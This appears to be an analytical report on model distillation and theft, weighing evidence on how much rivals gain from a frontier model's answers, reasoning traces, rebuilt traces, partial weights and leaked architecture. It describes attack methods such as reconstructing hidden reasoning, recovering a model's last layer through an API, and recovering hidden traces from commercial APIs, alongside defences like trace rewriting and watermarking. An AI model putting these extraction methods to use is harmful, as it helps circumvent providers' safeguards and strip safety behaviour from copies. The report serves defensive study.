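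| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (teacher), 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 9.3 on AIME. Even the smallest student scored three times as high, but it was 16 points behind GPT-4o on GPQA.

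Computing the share of the gap recovered also requires the student's score before training. The cleanest set of scores comes from Guha and colleagues, who tested their 7-billion-weight student before and after training on 1.2 million examples, and ran the same tests on its teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. R1's student of that size started from a mathematics-specialised version of the same Qwen model, so the ordinary version's scores are only a rough substitute for its scores before training.

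| Student and teacher | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues' 7 billion, QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 85% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 | 65.0 | 72% |
| DeepSeek's 7 billion, R1 | AIME 2024 | about 15 | 55.5 | 79.8 | about 63% |
| | GPQA Diamond | about 25 | 49.1 | 71.5 | about 52% |

The GPQA figures are less reliable than they look. Each question has four options, so a score of 24.6 is about what guessing would earn, and a model can score that low because it doesn't give its answer in the required form. If the student's real starting ability was worth 35 points, the 72% would become 62%. Scores after training also vary. Guha and colleagues scored R1's student at 33.2 on GPQA in their main comparison, but their average over 43 runs in a different analysis was 48.8, close to DeepSeek's figure. The first score implies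 that the student recovered 18% of the gap, and the second implies 49%.

DeepSeek also ran a comparison that better indicates what a thief would gain from R1's answers. It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no teacher's answers. That model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, compared with 72.6 and 62.1 for the student trained on R1's answers. So a rival who could afford the RL would have closed part of the gap to R1 without the answers. Training on the answers closed 78% of the gap between the RL-trained model and R1 on AIME, and 43% on GPQA. It was also cheaper, since the whole set of answers is about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

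These results don't contradict the 2023 explanation. The Qwen2.5 models were already much better at mathematics than the students of 2023, and R1's answers may mainly have taught them to use that ability at length. A large student needs little data, which supports this reading. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 examples from the API of a Google Gemini model. The resulting model scored 56.7 on AIME and 59.6 on GPQA, which is 16 points and 2.5 points below R1's student of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples. A small student needs far more data. In the series of models that led to *OpenThoughts*, a 7-billion-weight student trained on 17,000 examples scored 14.3 on AIME, no better than one without this training. About 114,000 examples raised the score to 29.3, and a million raised it to 60.7.

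The students were also sensitive to small changes in a problem. Guha and colleagues gave reasoning models a simple word problem in several versions that differed only in details such as the numbers. One of their 32-billion-weight students solved some versions almost every time and another version almost never. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. QwQ-32B, whose makers had used RL, was also inconsistent, so learning from another model's answers may not itself be the cause. A student can come within a few points of its teacher on AIME and still be much less dependable.

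### A closed teacher and a hazardous subject

Most of these experiments used teachers whose weights or full reasoning were public. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test whether training on its answers to harmless questions could make an open-weight model more capable in a neighbouring, hazardous area of chemistry. They trained four student models with 8 to 72 billion weights on answers to about 5,000 harmless questions, then had an AI judge compare the students' work on eight test tasks with reference answers.

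The best student, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, recovered 39% of the gap to Claude, and the smallest recovered 25%. In two controls that most distillation studies lack, students trained on their own answers or on a similar amount of text from open textbooks, and they gained little or got worse. This suggests the commercial model supplied something the students could not easily have got elsewhere, although school and undergraduate textbooks cover much less than a determined adversary could find.

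As in 2023, the result depended on how it was measured. Counting technical keywords put the recovery at 62%, while the AI judge put it at 39%. When the researchers planted errors in good answers, the keyword count detected only about a tenth of them and the judge about half. The judge also agreed with human experts 88% of the time on which of two answers was better. The 39% figure is therefore more believable, though it may still be too high, because the judge missed about half the errors.

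Each newer, stronger teacher model from Anthropic and from OpenAI produced a better student. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71% of the gap between its starting score and that of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Opus's lead over the original Llama was one and a half times Sonnet's, the student recovered only 47% of the gap to Opus. More data helped on some tasks up to 10,000 examples, the largest number tested, while on others the gains stopped at 500.

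The subject of the answers also mattered. Answers from the nearest harmless field recovered 34% in one set of runs, while answers from three less closely related fields recovered 7% to 17%. All were similar in length and form, so copying Claude's style can't explain the difference. This is consistent with the Natural Questions result, in which targeted examples succeeded and broad ones failed. A rival that wants a general-purpose model therefore has to collect answers across everything it wants the model to do.

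Kaunismaa and colleagues found that Claude's safeguards helped. Training on harmless answers recovered 34%, compared with 51% for training on the kind of answers the safeguards are meant to block. But switching to a newer teacher model more than offset this protection.

### How much computing power the answers save

Epoch AI guesses, on three pieces of evidence, that training on a leading model's answers lets a developer reach the same performance with several times less computing power. First, models trained on R1's answers matched the GPQA scores of models pretrained with several times as much computing power. On MATH, the saving was multiple orders of magnitude. Second, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. Third, OpenAI's "mini" models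 are plausibly several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch calls this evidence patchy. The savings vary enormously between benchmarks, and developers may have trained distilled models to do well on those benchmarks. The mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge, as one would expect if fine-tuning adds little knowledge. Small students also retain less of their teacher's ability, as R1's 1.5-billion-weight student did, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of ability. Two of the three pieces of evidence measure tokens or model size, neither of which converts neatly into computing power.

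DeepSeek's comparison with RL gives another reason to discount the MATH figure. The 32-billion-weight model trained by RL without a teacher scored 91.6 on MATH-500, and the one trained on R1's answers scored 94.3. Most of the apparent saving from copying on MATH was therefore available to anyone who knew how to train a reasoning model. But Epoch was too cautious when it described R1's students as learning from the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek says they learned from sampled text, which is closer to what an API customer can collect.

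"Several-fold" is a reasonable estimate for a follower whose model is much weaker than the teacher. But it covers only computing power, and a rival that has saved on pretraining still has to do the rest of post-training.

### What remains after the answers

In August 2026 Nathan Lambert, a specialist in post-training, argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this remaining work is most of the job. He wrote that companies use a stronger model's answers mainly to start post-training, often to give a model its first reasoning habits. These SFT datasets hold on the order of a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. Companies then do more rounds of generating and filtering data, and extensive RL. As they have scaled up RL, SFT has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert was responding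 to a claim that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as teachers during RL itself, which he thought would be too expensive and would help little because models make messy graders.

Lambert gave no measurements, but the published experiments support him for strong base models and much less for small ones. DeepSeek first trained its 671-billion-weight base model with RL alone, which raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9. RL alone brought the 32-billion-weight Qwen model to 47.0 and an older 7-billion-weight one to 22.3. Models of those two sizes trained on R1's answers reached 72.6 and 55.5. The weaker the base model, the more a teacher's answers added beyond what RL achieved. A company with a base model close to the frontier would mainly save time in reaching a result it could reach by itself.

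Guha and colleagues' results for 7-billion-weight models are mixed. Two other teams added RL to R1's student, which raised its average over twelve tests from 42.9 to 52.9 and 51.6, respectively. Guha and colleagues' own student, trained on better-chosen answers without RL, averaged 55.3. So in mid-2025, training a small model on better answers could still improve it as much as RL did. That comparison is old by the field's standards, and it covers mathematics, code and science questions with short, checkable solutions. It is weak evidence about models that carry out long tasks with tools, because a student doing those tasks has to recover from its own mistakes, and its teacher's transcripts may not contain the situations the student gets into.

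On-policy distillation, the method that Fu and colleagues used with their single mathematics question, addresses that problem directly, because the student learns from corrections to its own attempts. Lambert reports that developers increasingly rely on versions with several teachers. An API that returns only answers isn't enough for this method, so a rival needs the teacher's weights. The teacher may be an open model, the rival's own model or a stolen one. As post-training shifts towards this method, API outputs lose some of their value compared with weights.

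A teacher's answers don't reliably pass on its safeguards, either. The 2023 copies partly acquired ChatGPT's tendency to decline toxic requests. But when Guha and colleagues trained their student on reasoning data with no safety examples, the share of harmful requests that got a response with the most harmful grade rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

### Choosing a teacher

Lambert also claims that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and direct evidence supports this. QwQ-32B scores well below R1 on several tests, by 9 points on GPQA and 22 on a set of engineering entrance-exam problems. Yet Guha and colleagues found that students trained on QwQ's answers averaged 2 to 3 points higher than students trained on R1's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a slightly worse teacher than R1 for code and science. It was much worse on the 1,000 questions from *s1*, where its student scored 51.5 on GPQA and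 R1's student scored 63.6.

Part of the reason may be how a teacher writes. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models reason concisely while R1 spells out more detail, which may suit some students better than others. Sometimes the cause is as trivial as formatting. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored close to zero on programming because it does not mark its code the way the test software expects. Its student scored 0.5 on the same kind of test, presumably because it had learned the same habit.

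This is compatible with Kaunismaa and colleagues' finding that stronger teachers taught more. They compared successive models from the same companies, which probably write in similar ways, on tasks that depend on getting technical details right. Guha and colleagues compared models from different companies, mostly on problems where the method of reasoning matters more. A rival that wants reasoning habits can choose whichever teacher suits its student, but for specialised knowledge it probably needs a teacher that has that knowledge.

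This limits the value of stolen API outputs. QwQ and R1 both have open weights, so anyone can collect their answers without deceiving a provider, and open models have improved a great deal since. A closed model's answers save a rival time only where no open model would teach as well. Lambert's example is a research-level physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A company that is behind could collect a frontier model's answers to such problems and use them for a first round of supervised fine-tuning in a field where its own model can do very little.

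## Experiments on hiding or altering the reasoning

A student model usually learns much less from a teacher's answers alone than from its reasoning traces, so hiding the traces does reduce what a thief gains. The size of the reduction depends on what the provider still shows and on what the thief does next. Many providers show summaries in place of the traces, and these are also quite useful to a thief. Another model can write plausible reasoning to go with the answers, and a student that already reasons well may need little more than the teacher's actions. Later RL can close much of the remaining gap.

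### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A student model trained on hard mathematics questions paired only with final numbers has to learn to produce each answer in one step, without seeing how to reach it. A reasoning trace breaks the same problem into steps small enough to predict. R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens on one set of questions, including checks and abandoned attempts, so a student trained on them also learns to reason at length.

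A model can learn far more from another model's full reasoning traces than from its final answers alone. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on school-level word problems. It scored 74.9% after training on a teacher model's full traces and 6.1% after training on the final answers alone. This is an extreme case because those answers were bare results. A commercial model's answer usually contains a short worked solution, often with a summary of the reasoning, so an API customer has more to train on.

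### Rebuilding the trace

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a rival could get the benefit of a reasoning trace without seeing it. They trained a model to write detailed reasoning that leads to a given answer, using an open model's public traces as examples. The generated reasoning need not match the hidden original. *RECAST* (2026), which proposes a similar method, treats the rebuilt trace as a proxy for the hidden one. Rivals may already be trying this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses Moonshot of attempting to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

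The closed teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and collecting 10,000 of its answers and summaries cost $173. The students were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, both already post-trained. The reconstructor learned either from R1 or from a much weaker open model, a student of R1 with 1.5 billion weights. JEEBench consists of problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

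| Training data | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student as it was) | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Rebuilt traces, reconstructor taught by weak model | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, reconstructor taught by R1 | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
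| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Two comparisons that Zhang and colleagues emphasise make the method look stronger than it was. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after training on rebuilt traces, against 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. But it had scored 42.1% before any of this training, so the rebuilt traces added about 10 points, and most of the 36-point gap arose because training on summaries and answers lowered the score. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on rebuilt traces, against 19.7% after training on the weak model's own traces. It scored 28.3% with no training, so the rebuilt traces added about 3 points.

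One possible reason a good model's answers made the students worse is that the summaries tend to announce steps ("I'll compute this, then that") without carrying them out, and a student that copies them may stop working through problems. The students may also have become worse at formatting their output. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the students trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, with or without summaries, scored between 0% and 1.4%, compared with 28.9% for Qwen before training.

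The best rebuilt traces closed 27% of Qwen's gap to GPT-5.4 mini on JEEBench and 21% of Llama's on MATH-500. Training on R1's public traces would have closed 27% and 35% of these gaps, with no queries to OpenAI. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, and Zhang and colleagues expect rebuilding to be worthwhile when the closed teacher is well ahead of every open model. Qwen improved more when trained on rebuilt traces than on the weak model's own traces, which gives some support to this expectation, but the gain over no training was small.

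They also ran the experiment with R1 as the teacher, which allows a comparison with real traces. The real traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%. With the reconstructor taught by the weak model, traces rebuilt from answers and summaries raised it to 36.3%, and traces rebuilt from answers alone raised it to 29.7%. So hiding the trace but showing a summary removed about half the benefit, and hiding both removed about 90%. For Llama on MATH-500, the benefit fell by 54% and 85%, respectively.

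A good open model weakens that protection. When the reconstructor had learned from R1, removing GPT-5.4 mini's summaries lowered Qwen's JEEBench score only from 43.7% to 41.6%. Much of the useful reasoning probably came from R1, with GPT-5.4 mini supplying little beyond the answers.

### Reasoning in the student's own style

None of the rebuilt traces helped much with programming. When GPT-5.4 mini was the target, Qwen never scored above its starting 28.9% on LiveCodeBench, and Llama's score fell from 13.1% to about 10%. R1's real traces lowered Llama's score just as much.

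In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) got far worse results with the same reconstruction method on code. Wang trained a student model, a Qwen3.5 base model with 9 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from coding sessions. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and reasoning traces rebuilt by the method of Zhang and colleagues, the student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+ and 6.6% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems. The scores rose to 59.2% and 60.1% when Wang kept the answers but used reasoning written by a different model, which had been trained to imitate traces from the student's own family, Qwen.

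Wang also reports that the student scored higher when it trained on Qwen-style reasoning than on the teacher's own. With answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the student scored 64.6% and 52.4% after training on Fable's traces, and 68.3% and 59.5% after training on Qwen-style replacements.

That second result is weak evidence. Wang ran each condition once, and the HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable's traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and recovered to 64.6% within its run, so a lead of 3.7 points, or six problems, means very little. The MBPP+ lead is more believable because it held at all five checkpoints. The Fable traces came from a public dataset, and Wang treats them as the model's real reasoning. Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so the traces may have been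 summaries, which would make the replacements look better by comparison. Wang is the sole author, and the paper promotes a data service that supplies traces of this kind.

The collapse of the rebuilt traces is too large to dismiss, but it contradicts Zhang and colleagues less than it seems to. Their gains were in mathematics and science, and they suspected that a reconstructor with a mathematical style of reasoning was poorly suited to code. Wang used the method on long coding sessions and on a base model, which had no post-training to compensate for poor examples.

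GPT-6.1 Sol's answers may also have been unfamiliar to a Qwen model. Even with Qwen-style reasoning, the student scored only 0.6% on HumanEval+ at the first checkpoint and reached 59.2% only at the end of the run. The student with rebuilt traces peaked at 22.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.6% on MBPP+ before its scores fell, and Wang noticed that it increasingly repeated itself. Much of the final difference therefore came from a late breakdown, which might differ in a second run.

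According to both studies, a teacher's own trace isn't always the best text to learn from. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt R1's traces with a reconstructor taught by R1. Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH-500 when trained on the rebuilt traces and 72.2% when trained on the originals. They attribute the difference to dead ends in R1's reasoning, which a model that already has the answer can leave out. Style may also matter, but Wang concedes that the comparisons don't separate its effect from those of the other differences between the two methods.

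### Students that can already reason

All the students so far had to learn to reason at length from the stolen material. A serious rival in 2026 would start with a model that can already reason this way. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested such students on long tasks with tools. In AppWorld, a model runs everyday apps for a user, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes reported problems in real software. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion weights. They learned from the teacher's actions (the commands it issued), from its actions plus short summaries of its reasoning, or from its full traces. The table gives the percentage of tasks each student completed.

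| Teacher | Student and test | Before | Actions | Actions and summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 4 billion, AppWorld | 7.3 | 17.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
| | 32 billion, AppWorld | 11.5 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| | 4 billion, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| | 32 billion, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 4 billion, AppWorld | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | hidden |
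| | 32 billion, AppWorld | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | hidden |
| | 4 billion, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | hidden |
| | 32 billion, SWE-bench | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | hidden |

With the open teacher, summaries did at least as well as full traces in every row, although the difference was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench. Showing summaries instead of full traces would therefore have barely protected this teacher. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which completed 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks, actions alone closed 42% of the larger student's gap, and adding the API's own summaries closed 61%. Across the four Luna rows, the summaries accounted for between a quarter and two fifths of the total gain. Each SWE-bench result for Luna comes from a single run.

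A rival could still get some of that benefit if the summaries were withheld. A model that had never seen the open teacher's reasoning wrote explanations of the teacher's actions afterwards. These explanations gave the smaller student about two thirds of the benefit of real summaries on AppWorld.

Summaries helped here, though they had badly harmed the performance of the students trained by Zhang and colleagues, because Kopiczko and colleagues trained the student in a way that left its own reasoning largely intact. The summary only explained the action that followed. When they put the same summaries where the student's reasoning belonged, the smaller student's success rate on AppWorld fell from 34.5% to 23.4%. Training on full traces replaced the student's way of reasoning with the teacher's, and these students ran out of their token allowance on AppWorld much more often. The larger one did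 so in 35% of attempts, compared with about 10% when trained with summaries.

### Rewriting traces so that they teach badly

A provider can alter a reasoning trace instead of hiding it. In February 2026, Ma and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning in dense, formal language before the customer sees it, while keeping the answer correct. The teacher was the 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1. The scores are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

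| Test | Student | Clean traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama, 1 billion | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| | Llama, 3 billion | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH | Llama, 1 billion | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| | Llama, 3 billion | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Student models trained on the rewritten traces did little better than those trained on answers alone. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the students even worse. Difficult vocabulary alone can't explain the effect, because when the researchers told the teacher itself to reason in the same dense language, students learned from its traces about as well as before.

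This defence harms honest users less than earlier ones did. The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model was much larger and corrected some mistakes. A frontier company can't count on that gain, since it doesn't have a much stronger model to do the rewriting. When the teacher and rewriter were the same size, the teacher's accuracy stayed within a point of the original, and the 3-billion-weight student still lost 27 to 35 points. An AI judge rated the rewritten traces only slightly less readable than the originals, at 3.73 out of 5 compared with 3.96. That may understate the harm to users, since the instruction that worked best was to make the reasoning unclear to non-specialists, and many customers fall into that group. The provider also has to pay for a second model to process every response.

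The two earlier defences in the same comparison, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, change which words the teacher generates. Both made the teacher less accurate and its text unnatural and repetitive. The judge gave the text an overall rating of 2.7 for antidistillation sampling and 2.4 for DOGe, compared with 4.0 for the original traces.

Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant a watermark, an arbitrary association hidden in a tenth of the traces. With five test questions, they identified a Llama student of 8 billion weights in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. A watermark could help a company show that a rival trained a model on its traces, but it doesn't reduce what the thief gains.

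These results cover SFT on the text as the customer received it. A thief could also discard the rewritten trace and build a new one from the answer. Zhang and colleagues studied this case. Ma and colleagues tested discarding the trace but not building a new one.

### Reinforcement learning after the theft

Providers have some evidence of their own that hiding reasoning works. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its deployed systems. Shortening both the reasoning and the commentary between tool calls clearly reduced the fine-tuned models' gains on agentic coding and cyber tests, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that outsiders could recover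 hidden traces through the commercial APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that such tests, including Anthropic's, measure the student too early, because a capable rival would go on to train it with RL. They trained a Llama base model of 3 billion weights on either a teacher's full traces or traces that a weak model had expanded from summaries. The full traces produced the better student at first. After RL on mathematics problems, the two students scored essentially the same on the two harder tests. Results were much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

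A plausible explanation is that RL can reward a correct solution only if the student sometimes finds one. Training on traces lets the student solve more problems at least once in many attempts, and RL then makes it solve them more reliably. A rebuilt trace only has to help the student succeed occasionally, so it can be much cruder than the original.

Antidistillation sampling failed in the same way. At settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30%, the students lagged at first but almost caught up after RL. The damage lasted only at a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, and no company could sell a model that weakened. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a provider can't withhold enough information to stop copying without hurting its customers, since a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a rival collecting training data. They make an exception for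 restrictions on particular subjects, such as cybersecurity, where the loss to ordinary users may be acceptable.

Their experiments are small and cover only mathematics. Limited computing power kept the student models that received both kinds of training to 3 billion weights. The rewriting defence of Ma and colleagues has not been put through the same test.

RL also made the traces less useful to the thief. The Llama student averaged 24.3% on three mathematics tests with RL alone and 30.5% when it trained on full traces before RL. For three Qwen students, the traces added only 0.5 to 1.3 points to what RL achieved, so hiding the reasoning could hardly have lowered their scores.

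The teacher in the Llama and larger Qwen comparisons was a 14-billion-weight model trained with RL, so its traces may have added little for a student that was about to go through RL too. R1 was a far stronger teacher, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model gained much more from R1's traces than from RL alone. A hidden trace is therefore probably most useful to a rival when the teacher can solve problems that the rival's model would rarely solve during its own RL.

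## Experiments with partial weights, early checkpoints and leaked architecture

A rival who trains on the answers of another company's model still needs its own model to train. Stolen weights would provide one, even if the copy were incomplete, degraded or unfinished, but these kinds of copy differ enormously in value. An incomplete model barely works until the thief retrains it, and retraining restores knowledge better than reasoning. A compressed copy can be nearly as good as the original. A complete checkpoint from before post-training saves most of the final training run, though it saves less as companies spend more on RL. Knowing a few facts about the architecture saves a rival almost nothing.

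### What outputs reveal about the architecture

An API can leak exact facts about a model's structure. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This also revealed the models' widths (how many numbers represent each token between layers), which were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers recovered only the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and estimated that the full last layers would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the results and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths.

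Outputs reveal the width because the last layer turns a short list of numbers into a long one. For a prompt *p*, the model computes

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

where *g(p)* is a list of *h* numbers (*h* is the width), *W* is the last layer, and *z* contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but a model computes all its scores from only a few thousand numbers. If the width is 2,048, then 2,048 sufficiently different lists of scores contain every pattern the layer can produce, and any further list is just a mixture of them. The width is the number of lists at which this starts to happen. The method was off by at most one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

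This is very far from a working copy. In the original LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or 0.4% of the total. The recovered layer also differs from the real one by an unknown transformation, so the thief couldn't simply attach it to other layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond a single layer and no immediate practical consequences. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper but detects only another dimension there, the size of a bottleneck.

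OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The method depended on features that let customers see token probabilities and make chosen tokens more or less likely. Having both features at once made it about ten times cheaper.

The width is useful to a rival mainly as a clue to a model's size and therefore its cost. It is one of many hyperparameters, and the makers of open-weight models publish the widths of their models.

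### Some of the layers

Some AI companies might want to install their models in customers' data centres while keeping a few layers in protected hardware. Research on this idea shows what a thief could do with the unprotected layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, hid some layers of open models, replaced them with random weights, and trained the rebuilt models on the original models' answers to about 51,000 prompts. The table shows what percentage of the original's benchmark scores each rebuilt model reached on average.

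| Hidden layers | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Llama 2, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Phi-2, 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 77.9 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| First one or two layers | 21.9 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| All but the first six | 21.8 | 24.4 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| All layers | 22.8 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

For the largest model, someone with 78 of the 80 layers did no better than someone with none. Even the 22% comes mostly from guessing. On a test with two options per question, the rebuilt model reached 63% of the original's score, about what random guessing would achieve. It scored almost nothing on programming, mathematics and trivia.

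Early layers matter because every later layer builds on their results. Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified network of unlimited depth. If a layer before a certain transition point is replaced with a random one, the network's output no longer distinguishes one token from another. In the Llama model with 7 billion weights, the transition came at about the fourteenth of 32 layers. The published version, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2025), also concludes that hiding early layers protects a model better than hiding late ones.

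*Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes a similar failure. The researchers reset some of the weights inside the layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and tried to relearn them from the original model's output probabilities. The rebuilt model's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens its predictions are spread across, was above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original.

Both groups were testing protections they had designed themselves, so they had little reason to try hard to break them. Training on 51,000 examples is ordinary fine-tuning, but a large company could retrain the same partial weights on billions of tokens.

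### Retraining an incomplete copy

Research on pruning gives a better idea of what a large company could achieve. Pruning means deleting parts of a model, either whole layers or a portion of every layer, and usually retraining what is left. The chip company NVIDIA uses it to make small models from large ones. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes cutting an NVIDIA model from 15 billion weights to 8 billion and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The pruned model scored 63.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 66.6 for the full model. An older NVIDIA model with 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on 40 times as many tokens, scored 54.7.

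Later projects also report large savings. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral derived models with 3 to 14 billion weights from one with 24 billion. It trained them on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, whereas Llama 3 took 15 trillion and Qwen3 36 trillion. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) reports using 360 times fewer tokens than training a family of models from scratch would take. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), NVIDIA halved a Llama model with 8 billion weights. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that retraining the halved model took 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 chips, or roughly $28,000 to $92,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

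A thief with an incomplete copy would probably save less than this. These developers had the whole model, so they could work out which parts to keep and use the original as a teacher during retraining, with all its token probabilities. A thief would have no such teacher and would have to work with whichever parts were stolen.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a thief's situation by retraining pruned models on ordinary text. They removed 16 of the 32 layers from the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. On eight tests of common sense, science and reading, the pruned model averaged 35.4% before retraining and 61.9% after retraining on 10 billion tokens, compared with 74.0% for the whole model. A model of the same shape that started from random weights needed 50 billion tokens to reach 60.7%, so starting from the original layers reduced the training needed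 by about four fifths.

The saving shrank with longer training but did not disappear. The model with inherited layers scored 68.0% after 250 billion tokens, slightly better than the 67.3% the other model reached after 500 billion. Inheriting half the layers therefore still halved the training data needed for a similar score. Nobody knows whether that holds at the tens of trillions of tokens that companies now use.

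The saving also depends on how much of the model is left. In other experiments, Xu and colleagues pruned a model they had trained on 200 billion tokens, then trained each version on 50 billion more.

| Layers kept, of 32 | Score with inherited layers | Score from random weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64.4 | 60.7 | +3.7 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 55.2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 51.7 | 51.0 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 48.1 | 48.3 | −0.2 |

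Keeping a quarter of the layers gave only a small advantage, and keeping two layers gave none. Keeping a portion of every layer worked better, with a lead of about 5 points even with 81% of the weights removed. These experiments measure a head start on a smaller model. None tried to rebuild the missing part, though a thief would probably want the original at full size.

These tests also overstate a damaged model's abilities, because most of them only require choosing between options. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion weights and retrained them on the original models' answers. The Llama model kept nearly 90% of its performance on classification tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write something, mostly mathematics and code. Training specifically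 for GSM8K, a mathematics test, raised its score there to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the whole model. Without certain middle layers, Llama often got even simple arithmetic like (7 + 5) − 6 wrong.

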